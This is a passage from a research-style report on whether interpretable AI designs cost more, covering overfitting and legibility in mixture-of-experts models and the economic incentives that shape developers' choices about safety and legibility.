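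The dense models got slightly worse at eight passes and much worse beyond 64. The MoEs got noticeably worse at four passes but stayed ahead of the dense models up to 16, and were behind at 32. The table shows average losses for the 80-million models over five runs. The MoE has 64 experts per layer, four of them active, and 244 million parameters in total.

| Model | Passes | Training loss | Loss on unseen text |
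|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.81 |
| MoE | 1 | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.48 |
| MoE | 32 | 3.17 | 6.32 |

After 32 passes over the training text, the MoE fits that text far better than the dense model does but predicts new text far worse, which is consistent with memorisation.

How quickly a model overfits depends mainly on its total parameter count. Repeating data affected a dense model with 194 million parameters about as strongly as it affected MoEs with 158 million to 244 million total parameters, even though those MoEs used only 82 million per token. Adding experts or enlarging them made overfitting worse. Because routing adds weights, it helps less on repeated data, whereas Frantar and colleagues suspected that weight sparsity would help more.

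The pattern was similar for web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, with dense models overtaking mixture-of-experts models between 16 and 32 passes. Quadrupling the total training tokens hardly changed it. Quality filtering didn't prevent it either, and one pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over a strictly filtered selection. Mixing in fresh web text reduced the damage from repeating scientific papers but not from repeating code. Jha and colleagues suggest that the fresh text needs to be similar in meaning to the repeated text to help.

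The crossover point could move with better tuning, because all the models were trained with the same learning rate, and Tian and colleagues found that MoEs and dense models do best with different ones.

### Dropout and specialised experts

Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, randomly switches off some of a network's units during training so that the network can't rely on any particular combination. Jha and colleagues tried rates of up to 40%. High rates made models worse when the text was mostly new but greatly reduced the damage from repetition. With high enough dropout, MoEs beat dense models even at 64 passes over the data. Randomly dropping the whole output of an expert or of the feedforward part had a similar effect. None of these methods matched training on the same number of tokens without repetition.

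Other common remedies made little difference, including limits on the size of each update and random noise in the router's input. Weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, didn't help much at the strengths tested. The paper cites work on dense models in which a tenfold increase in weight decay cut a measure of overfitting by about 70%, so stronger settings might help MoEs too.

Jha and colleagues looked for the cause in the routing. Every 200 steps, they checked which expert scored highest for each token in a fixed sample. At the first check, the top experts matched the starting model's no more often than chance. By step 400, a tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens had kept the same top expert since the previous check, and by the end more than 95% had.

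Each expert therefore receives much the same tokens for most of training. In the 32-pass run, four of the 64 experts handle each token, so an average expert would process only about 3 million of the 50 million distinct tokens, while a dense layer processes all of them. The expert would then process those 3 million again on every later pass.

To measure specialisation, the team switched off one expert at a time in the finished model and recorded how much the loss rose. A large rise means the other experts can't replace the missing one. Going from one pass over the training data to 32 multiplied the typical rise by 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and by 2.3 in models with 128. The models with more experts also overfitted more. Dropout made the experts less specialised at every level of repetition.

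This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that specialisation causes overfitting. When all the text was fresh, models with fewer experts had more specialised ones, yet those models overfitted less when the text was repeated. The role of routing is also unclear, because Jha and colleagues report in one place that dropout made routing less stable and in another that it made routing more stable.

The link matters for legibility because an expert with a distinct job should be easier to describe than one that shares its work with others. If so, a developer training an MoE on scarce text may have to choose between better predictions and more distinct experts. However, switching an expert off shows only that the model depends on it. An expert that has memorised random passages would also score highly on this test, even though nobody could describe its job in a sentence.

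### Equal parameters, compute and data

Li, Xuyang and colleagues found that MoEs can beat dense models with the same total parameters, training compute and distinct tokens. This seems to conflict with the results on repeated text, particularly since the MoEs repeated their data and the dense models didn't.

In the largest comparison, a dense model and an MoE each had about 6.5 billion parameters, 68 billion distinct training tokens and the same compute budget. The dense model made one pass over its data. The MoE had only 20% of its parameters active, so it could make 4.65 passes. On new text, the MoE scored 0.4590 bits per character and the dense model scored 0.4736 (lower is better). An identical MoE trained on 316 billion distinct tokens scored 0.4543, so repeating data reduced the MoE's advantage over the dense model by about a quarter.

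| | Li, Xuyang and colleagues | Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MoE's total parameters | Same as the dense model's | 3 times as many (main 80-million MoE) |
| Passes over the text | Dense 1, MoE 4.65 | Same for both, from 1 upwards |
| Distinct tokens per MoE parameter | About 10 | 6.5 at one pass, 0.2 at 32 passes |
| Better model | MoE | MoE up to 16 passes, dense at 32 |

The studies are compatible. Jha and colleagues also found MoEs ahead at four or five passes over the data. When they found dense models ahead, the MoE had one-fiftieth as many distinct tokens per parameter as the MoE in Li, Xuyang and colleagues' equal-resource study. It also had three times as many parameters as the dense model, while the equal-resource study matched total parameter counts.

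The equal-resource result also has weaknesses. The dense model trained on only about 10 tokens per parameter, half the usual recommendation. In a smaller comparison, at 3.3 billion parameters, the dense model had about 19 tokens per parameter, and the MoE's lead shrank from 0.0146 to 0.0076 bits per character. Repetition also seems to have damaged factual knowledge more than the average loss suggests. After fine-tuning, the large MoE scored 32.9% on MMLU when its pretraining text had all been fresh, but 24.6% when the text had been repeated, which is no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

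In the same study, both kinds of model made a single pass over 130 billion distinct tokens. A dense model with 6.5 billion parameters scored 0.4594, and an MoE of the same total size with 20% of its parameters active scored 0.4703. The dense model learned more from each token but used 4.7 times as much compute. Jha and colleagues matched active parameters instead of total parameters, and in their experiments the MoE learned more from a single pass.

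An MoE can make up for its weaker results after one pass by using the saved compute to repeat the text. With 4.65 passes over 68 billion distinct tokens, it matched the dense model trained on 130 billion, using about half the compute. The dense model made only one pass over its data, so repetition may explain most of the near-halving in data. Earlier results on repetition suggest that two passes over 65 billion tokens are almost as good as one over 130 billion. If so, a dense model could save nearly as much data by repeating its text, but the MoE would still need only about half the compute.

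## How legible mixture-of-experts models are

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) routing already saves compute, so if it also made networks easier to read, its interpretability tax would be negative, at least when measured in compute. Some evidence suggests that neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than those in dense models. Whole experts look less promising, because people can often give an expert a descriptive label, but the label is a poor guide to which text the expert will process.

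### Superposition in toy models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) extended the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to MoEs. Each network had to compress 100 features into a few numbers and then recover them. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions. The MoEs had the same total number of parameters, split into four experts with five dimensions each, ten with two, or 20 with one. Each MoE used a fifth or a quarter of its experts for each input.

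The dense network packed the most features into each dimension. The MoEs packed fewer, and the number fell towards one per dimension as the experts increased. This is probably because any two features in a dense network can interfere with each other, while in an MoE only features in the same expert can.

The dense network also recovered the features more accurately, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, so superposition was useful here. But the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew, so among the MoEs, less superposition went with lower loss. The dense network had the advantage of more compute, using all 20 dimensions on every input while the MoEs used four or five.

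Chaudhari and colleagues call a network more monosemantic when it has less superposition, which isn't what the term usually means. Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a person could read individual neurons. It also leaves out attention, multiple layers and language, and its features are artificial and independent of each other.

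The paper shows that an MoE could in principle avoid superposition altogether by having a separate expert for each combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and up to five active at once, this would require about 75 million experts.

### Single neurons in released models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in six MoE and six dense language models. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, positions in LaTeX formulas, elements of code, and simple properties such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which had the concept, and trained probes on one to 64 neurons. If one neuron predicts the concept about as well as 64 do, the concept is probably concentrated in that neuron.

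In the MoEs, one neuron was often nearly enough for a probe to identify a concept. Probes on the dense models did worse with one neuron but caught up as they used more. The MoEs did better on almost every concept, and those with lower activation ratios (the share of experts used per token) had the cleanest neurons. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts per token (0.25), scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 (about 0.06). OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many total parameters, so extra capacity probably doesn't fully explain the MoEs' advantage.

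However, the method favours MoEs. The reported score for a concept comes from the best layer in a dense model but from the best expert in any layer of an MoE, so the MoE score is chosen from many more probes. The researchers also tested each expert's probe on fewer tokens, because they used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. The table gives rough figures based on the paper's description. The last column shows the highest test score that luck would typically produce if every probe had a true accuracy of 80%.

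| Model | Activation ratio | Probes to choose from | Average test tokens per probe | Best score by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 1 | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 313 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

The true effect must be smaller than this, because real probes vary in quality and most experts have little to do with any given concept. But chance alone would produce the same ranking that Herbst and colleagues found, with MoEs ahead of dense models and the sparsest MoE ahead of the others.

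The router's filtering can also make test scores misleading. Suppose 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are nouns. Unless the researchers rebalance the sample after filtering, a probe that always predicts "noun" gets an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1 without using the neuron. A neuron can also pass the test while missing most of a concept. If one expert receives an eighth of all nouns, even a neuron that perfectly detects nouns within that expert misses the other seven-eighths.

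The models also differ in more than routing. An expert in Qwen3 has 768 neurons and one in Mixtral has 14,336. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying the layers of a dense model, which could explain why the experts specialise so little. The toy networks make it plausible that sparse routing itself produces cleaner neurons. A better test would be to train dense and MoE models on the same text, then probe both on all the tokens, with the same number of tries for each.

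### Naming an expert and predicting it

Herbst and colleagues also treated each expert as a single unit and tried to describe what it does. If this worked, it would take far less compute than training sparse autoencoders. They covered every expert in 14 layers across three models, roughly 1,100 experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages in which it had the largest effect on the model's internal state and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a one-sentence label. Gemini then used the label to sort 20 new passages, half of them strong examples for that expert and half for other experts. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

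To check that the labels describe what the experts do, the researchers wrote prompts based on the labels. One label implied that an expert completes common idioms, so they measured how much that expert contributed to "room" in "the elephant in the room". They did this for 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer. On prompts written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time.

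OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts on each token, so being among the top eight contributors means little more than being chosen by the router. An average expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% figure for unrelated prompts is no better than chance. The first result is still informative, because a randomly chosen expert would be in use on only about one token in eight.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applied the same labelling procedure to two models and used a harder test. It drew passages from ordinary text instead of only the strongest examples, made 15% of them positive instead of half, and instructed the scoring model to reject loose matches.

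| | Original test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of passages that used the expert | 50% | 15% |
| F1 from always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| F1 of the labels | Above 0.8 for most experts | 0.31 on OLMoE, 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b |

On OLMoE, the labels did slightly worse than a list of the 100 tokens that each expert handles most often. About a fifth of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. Herbst and colleagues describe such failures themselves. Gemini labelled one expert as predicting verbs of achievement because a few of the expert's examples contained words like "defeat" and "prevail", but the expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

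The two tests measure somewhat different things. A label might correctly describe what an expert does in the 20 examples where its effect is largest without predicting when the router will choose it. But legibility depends on prediction, and most of an expert's activity falls outside those examples.

Lasy and colleagues got better results with a sparse autoencoder. They found the features that best predict when the router chooses an expert, then had a language model summarise them. These descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Even so, on gpt-oss-20b fewer than half of the passages that the descriptions picked out had used the expert. The method also needs a sparse autoencoder, which expert-level labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

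They attribute the poor labels to experts specialising in several unrelated things. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its use and sorted them by meaning, using about 50 groups. If an expert had one coherent subject, its features should fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. In both models, an expert's features fell into 11 groups on average. One expert responded to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. The 50 groups may split some sensible subjects, so 11 somewhat overstates the disorder, but it is still far from one.

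One expert can handle both code and recipes with little interference because the two rarely appear in the same passage. This resembles superposition, except that whole subjects share an expert instead of features sharing a neuron. The neurons can each be easy to read even when no single label fits the expert. For example, an expert might have one set of neurons for code and another for cooking.

### Subjects, words or operations

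Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers report that text from different subjects tends to activate different experts. Lasy and colleagues cite later work in which a model kept most of its coding ability after half its experts were removed, and in which switching off a few experts controlled whether a model refused unsafe requests. They point out that these results show that certain experts take part in a task, but not that those experts do only that task.

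Mixtral's developers found no obvious link between experts and subjects. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports a similar finding from grouping tokens by how an ordinary MoE routed them. The groups corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

Herbst and colleagues argue for a third view, in which experts perform narrow operations such as closing LaTeX brackets, continuing a sentence after "and", and completing the names of chemicals. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's output departed from the average for its layer. The departure was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence of narrow specialisation. But splitting categories more finely almost always increases this kind of measure, because differences within a broad category can cancel out. Their finding that outputs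 become much more distinctive in late layers is more convincing, because that comparison uses the same number of clusters throughout.

Some results suggest that experts barely specialise by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that does most of the processing whatever the subject. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the groups of leading experts for different subjects overlapped by about 87% on average. The lowest overlap was 53%, in Qwen3.

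Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute these patterns to the router scoring experts from a token's internal state alone, so that tokens with similar states get similar experts. Explaining the routing therefore requires explaining the internal states, which is the original problem of interpretability. Different states can also lead to the same experts, so the choice of expert carries less information than the state.

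They then tested whether routing follows content as people would expect. They compared the experts activated by solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same share as one model's solutions to different problems. A model's writing style seems to have affected routing as much as the mathematics did.

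The experts a model uses while reading a prompt are also a poor predictor of the experts it will use to answer. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts. The patterns diverged once the model began to write its answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers hardly affected the model's predictions of the prompts but harmed its predictions of the answers much more.

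Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to a layer's output and took the top 6.25% for each type of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. In six models, two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different types and about 6% for random sets. So some neurons specialize in particular subjects, but the experts that contain them also serve other subjects.

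The experts still differ in which subjects they handle most. For a typical subject, between 13% and 23% of the experts held most of the neurons specific to that subject, and the router sent those experts more of the subject's text. This uneven spread would make experts look specialised in one study and mixed in another. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons, so a set of "mathematics neurons" partly reflects how the questions were written.

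This account seems the most plausible so far, but it weakens the case for reading models expert by expert. Following the model's medical knowledge, for example, would require tracking neurons in many experts at once. The neurons also keep changing roles during pretraining, even after the ranking of experts has settled. The dispute may last a while, because nobody knows the correct way to divide ordinary text into subjects. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that recent measures of specialisation are also hard to interpret.

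### Training experts to specialise

All of this concerns models that developers trained for performance. If training also pushes experts to specialise, loss and legibility could improve together, or one could improve while the other gets worse. Lowering the activation ratio may improve both, since it reduces loss at a given compute budget and perhaps makes neurons easier to interpret. Making experts follow categories that people recognise seems to reduce performance slightly.

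EMO is the best experiment on this because it compares two models with the same architecture and training data. Each has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. The ordinary MoE's router chooses eight of 128 experts for each token. EMO's router first averages its scores over a whole document to select a pool of experts, then chooses each token's experts from that pool. The size of the pool varies at random between documents. Most documents are about one subject, so sharing a pool encourages experts to specialize by subject without anyone labeling the text.

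After a trillion tokens, the two models scored as follows.

| Test | Ordinary MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice benchmarks | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five benchmarks with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO comes close to the ordinary MoE, which Wang, Bhagia and Min say it matches, but it is behind on four of the five rows and by one point on average. After 130 billion tokens it was behind on the same four rows, by 0.7 points on average, so the gap is probably not just noise. Between those two stages, the ordinary model gained about two points each time its training data doubled. At that rate, gaining one point takes roughly 40% more training. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that even a gap this small could matter to a developer paying for the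 compute.

In return, EMO's routing became much easier to describe. When the team grouped tokens by routing, the groups corresponded to topics such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. For most pairs of subjects, the similarity in average expert use was above 0.6 in the ordinary MoE and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. EMO could also answer questions about a subject with only the most relevant quarter of its experts, losing about one point, compared with ten or more for the ordinary MoE.

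These measures apply to groups of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min didn't test whether a person could predict when a particular expert would be active, or whether EMO's neurons were cleaner. An AI model named the topics, and the labels for OLMoE showed that a sensible name can predict very little.

EMO also depended on a change to the penalty that evens out the experts' workload. Developers often calculate this penalty over a handful of documents at a time. If those documents are all about medicine, the penalty pushes medical tokens towards every expert, which works against specialisation and made EMO's training unstable. Calculating it over many documents allows each document to use only a few experts, as long as all the experts are used overall. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick support this by proving that, in a simplified router, balancing removes the influence of whatever all the tokens have in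 common. They suggest this is why specialisation disappeared when earlier researchers balanced over small batches.

A developer could go further and assign experts to categories directly. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) tested this with 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A network with one expert per category reconstructed the sketches with an error of 16.6. A network that learned its own division did best with seven experts, with an error of 15.7. Part of the gain may come from the two extra experts, but the network also grouped sketches in ways the labels did not, such as putting simple cat faces with human ones or separating different ways of drawing the same thing. That division still correlated strongly with the human categories (0.80), so the categories were useful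 but incomplete.

### Designs with cleaner or smaller experts

Another approach is to make the neurons in each expert more selective, whatever the expert's subject. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, started with small dense models trained on records of chess games. Because the position of every piece is known, they could check how well single neurons indicate facts about the board. Widening the layers improved this measure. The widest model scored 0.53, while a narrower model with a sparse autoencoder and a similar total number of parameters scored 0.45. Activating fewer neurons usually helped too, but the sparsest models were not always the most legible.

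An MoE is in effect a very wide layer in which most neurons are off, and Yang and colleagues built MoE-X to exploit this sparsity. Its experts use ReLU, which leaves many neurons at zero, and its router favors experts with the fewest estimated active neurons. They report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and that its neurons are easier to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. But GPT-2 is a dense model, so the comparison doesn't show whether these changes make an MoE worse at predicting text. A router that selects experts for their sparsity might choose less useful ones, and measuring that effect requires a comparison with an ordinary MoE of the same size.

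*Monet* has 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separately would be impractical, so the design builds them from shared parts, and the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts (512 in this case). If each expert is small enough, it might handle a single concept, as a sparse autoencoder feature is meant to. According to the *Monet* project page, this is possible "while maintaining model performance". Lasy and colleagues agree that routing becomes easier to interpret with far more experts, but warn that such designs can need more experts than is optimal for compute.

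There would be enough small experts of this sort for code and cookery to each have their own, so the two would not have to share a label. The forum post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures* reports on an attempt to build on Monet and an earlier design called PEER. Its author says the attempt could fail, but that failure might at least show why this kind of structure is harder to build into a model than to extract afterwards.

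## Whether developers gain or lose by choosing legible models

A developer who knows the interpretability tax on a design still has to work out what legibility is worth. Customers and the public get much of that value, and rivals benefit if the design delays the developer. A developer may therefore reject a legible design that would benefit society overall.

### The adoption inequality

A developer gains from a legible design if

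V > (m − 1) × B.

Here B is the cost of the best opaque model the developer could build, m is the cost of an equally good legible model divided by B, and V is the dollar value of legibility. The right-hand side is the interpretability tax in dollars. Both costs include training and running the model.

Part of V comes from cheaper debugging and control. Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts in Steerling-8B cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. If labels cost $5 each (an invented price), suppression would save $50,000 in labelling, but 29% is still far too high for most products.

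Legibility can also win customers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which can keep opaque models out of that market. Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a commercial advantage in industries that pay a premium for explanations.

The rest of V comes from fewer accidents. This part is worth s × Δp × L to the developer, where Δp is how much legibility lowers the probability of an accident, L is the harm in dollars that the accident would do, and s is the share of that harm the developer would bear.

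### Three designs on a $100 million budget

The table assumes the best opaque model costs $100 million. It uses the low end of OpenAI's estimate for weight sparsity, an optimistic figure for a concept module, and an invented 20% saving.

| | Weight sparsity | Concept module | Structure that saves compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost relative to an equally good opaque model | 100 times | 1.04 times | 0.8 times |
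| Interpretability tax | $9.9 billion | $4 million | −$20 million |
| Cost of the opaque model that a $100 million legible one would match | $1 million | $96 million | $125 million |

Developers couldn't justify weight sparsity at this price on ordinary commercial grounds. If it lowered the probability of an accident by one percentage point, the accident would have to cost about $990 billion, and the developer would have to pay all of it. Otherwise, developers would adopt weight sparsity only if a government banned opaque models for every competitor. Even Gao and colleagues aim only for research models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

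Developers would need much less pressure to accept an extra cost of 4%. It could be enough for customers to pay slightly more for a readable model, or for legal liability to increase modestly. Madsen and colleagues calculate that their concept module makes up 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model and would make up less than 1% in a model the size of the leading ones. But the module may also make the model worse at predicting text. By the earlier conversion, a 1% higher loss at equal compute would raise the extra cost to about $18 million.

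Developers need no outside pressure to adopt a legible structure that saves compute, provided that no opaque design saves as much. This condition matters for mixture-of-experts routing, which saves far more than 20% compared with a dense model, because a developer who already uses it has to compare an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with a more legible one. The tax for EMO, the version with experts grouped by subject, would be about $40 million on this budget by the earlier rough conversion.

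Legible designs also compete with other safety measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who adopt the measures that cut risk most per unit of cost, sometimes only up to a limit. Suppose a concept module cuts accident risk by one percentage point for $4 million, and monitoring the model's outputs cuts it by half a point for $1 million. A developer willing to spend $4 million would buy the monitoring first and then couldn't afford the module, even if it was worth the price.

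### Harm to customers and the public

A developer's choice can differ from the best one for society because other people bear much of the harm from accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

Suppose the concept module earns the developer $1 million from debugging and customers, and cuts the probability of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. Legibility is then worth $11 million to society, more than the $4 million tax. If the developer would pay for only 20% of the harm, legibility is worth $3 million to the developer, which is less than the tax, so the developer chooses the opaque model. The developer would choose the legible model if its share of the harm rose above 30%.

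Customers can also receive benefits that the developer doesn't. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The firms bear the losses from errors such as toxic output or bad legal advice. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety before negotiating fees, so it receives only part of the value the investment creates and may invest too little.

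For example, better explanations might be worth $600,000 to each of ten banks, but the provider might be able to charge them only half of that. It would then earn $3 million from a feature that cost it $4 million, even though the feature was worth $6 million to the banks.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors that more safety training can reduce, but not catastrophes.

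### The cost of arriving late

A legible design can also make a developer fall behind its competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories competing through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. In the model, installed compute doubles every six months, and at any given level of capability, a laboratory's speed is proportional to the square root of its research compute. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

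If the interpretability tax means that each step of progress takes m times as much research compute, Gan's formula gives the length of the period in months as

T = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√m).

If a legible model needs 4% more compute, choosing it delays a laboratory by about a week. If it needs twice as much, the delay is four months, and if it needs 100 times as much, the delay is 33 months. Growth in available compute limits these delays, but a laboratory delayed by 33 months would still lose a race that its rivals finish in 18 months.

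In Gan's analysis, three racing laboratories take 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would have them take 69. The laboratories move faster when racing partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and partly because arriving sooner improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. In the main scenario, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total catastrophe risk, by at least 0.083. Without competition for the prize, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough.

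These numbers aren't forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose that speed. The more general result is that one laboratory's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Similarly, a laboratory that adopts an expensive legible design alone falls behind, whereas requiring the design of every laboratory would delay them all and have less effect on who wins.

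In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A developer that is behind might therefore be the quickest to give up a legible design, although the experiment didn't test legibility.

### The safety tax

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the safety tax, the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. If a developer makes a model legible for safety reasons, the interpretability tax is part of this cost.

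In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster takes the prize away from everyone. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is the compute it spends on safety, p is its performance, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The number θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β.

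If α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 but fall by 29% when θ is 2. In the second case, the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes.

The same threshold applies when identical developers choose their own spending. Cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ exceeds α/β, which is 1 in this example. A legible structure that saves compute acts partly like a cut in the price of compute, so it could make a race more dangerous unless it also makes safety easier to achieve.

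The safety tax can disappear if the market rewards only safe systems. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars are both capable and safe. If customers demanded legibility in the same way, competition would push developers towards legible models.

Governments could also pay the tax through subsidies. In the model, making compute cheap enough for one developer brings the probability of a disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger by pushing rivals to put less effort into safety, even when the subsidy goes to a somewhat more cautious developer. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically for many parameter values but didn't prove them.

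### Taking a safety gain as extra performance

If legibility makes a powerful model safer, a developer may release a more powerful model than it otherwise would. This is called risk compensation. Suppose a developer can release a cautious version of a model or a bold one. Winning the market is worth $100 million. An accident costs the developer $50 million and rules out winning.

| Version | Chance of an accident | Chance of winning without one | Expected payoff |
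|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 40% | $35.5 million |
| Bold, opaque | 30% | 60% | $27 million |
| Bold, somewhat legible | 15% | 60% | $43.5 million |
| Bold, highly legible | 3% | 60% | $56.7 million |

If the bold version is available only as an opaque model, the developer releases the cautious version and accepts a 5% risk of an accident. If legibility halves the bold version's risk, the developer releases that version instead, and the risk rises to 15%. If legibility lowers the bold version's risk further, to 3%, the developer still releases it.

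The result changes if losing to a rival costs another $100 million. The developer then chooses the opaque bold version from the start, with an expected loss of $1 million instead of $21.5 million. Halving the bold version's risk cuts the actual risk from 30% to 15%, since the developer was already choosing that version.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states racing to deploy risky technologies. They find that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest versions, making those versions safer can reduce total risk less than expected or even increase it.

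Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, expects competitors to use up some or all of a safety gain when they still have room to improve performance. If they already perform as well as they practically can, the gain reduces risk. The group thinks a net increase in risk is unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. The example above produces a net increase partly because the developer can choose between only two versions. With many versions in between, the developer might use up only part of the gain.

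Risk compensation is therefore most likely when developers would hold back a capable model out of caution but release it if it were slightly more legible. A rule limiting the overall risk of a released model would reduce this effect. Requiring only legibility would still let developers take more risk elsewhere.

### Medical images and leading language models

Developers are more likely to recover the cost of adding structure when examples are expensive and experts already use a small set of concepts. In the earlier knee example, the legible model was cheaper when new X-rays were expensive, so a hospital would need no outside pressure to choose it. When the X-rays were already in an archive, the legible model cost about $27,000 more, which the hospital could recover if the model prevented a few serious mistakes.

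Needing fewer X-rays for training is a weaker reason for a hospital to choose a legible model if an opaque one can manage with equally few. Suppose a network could do so when trained on the same expert ratings but free to ignore them when predicting the grade. The hospital would then have reason to choose the legible model only if it valued being able to read and correct the ratings.

For leading language models, compute and release dates matter more. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to less careful competitors. Developers who run short of good text might pay for better sample efficiency, but Meta's CoCoMix reduced the number of training tokens needed without giving its concepts readable names.

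### Who has adopted legible designs

Guide Labs, a small company, is the clearest example of adoption. It announced the release of its model's weights on 23 February 2026 in *Steerling-8B*. It sells access to its models through an API, according to Y Combinator's *Guide Labs*.

Steerling-8B is a far smaller project than those in the $100 million example. Its main training run would take about 53,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would cost roughly $130,000, excluding staff, failed runs and labelling. A start-up can therefore afford to train such a model, but its existence is little evidence of what a leading laboratory would give up by using the same design.

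Leading laboratories have studied legible designs but, as far as is publicly known, have not used them in commercial language models. OpenAI has released its weight-sparse models for research, and Meta has published CoCoMix. Mixture-of-experts models are widely used, but not for their legibility.

Anthropic has put more effort into understanding models after training. In his essay, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Better tools would make built-in structure less attractive, because a developer would accept the tax it imposes only for what it adds beyond those tools. If the tools prove unreliable, as Adebayo argues they are, built-in structure becomes more valuable.

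### What the rules reward

Current rules create only limited demand for legible language models. A lender that has to explain mortgage decisions can often use a small model with a few meaningful inputs, such as income and debt. Rudin's examples suggest that such models can perform almost as well as less legible ones, so requiring lenders to explain their decisions may do little to encourage legible neural networks.

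Rules for leading AI developers mostly concern their safety practices. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. A developer can meet these requirements with an opaque model.

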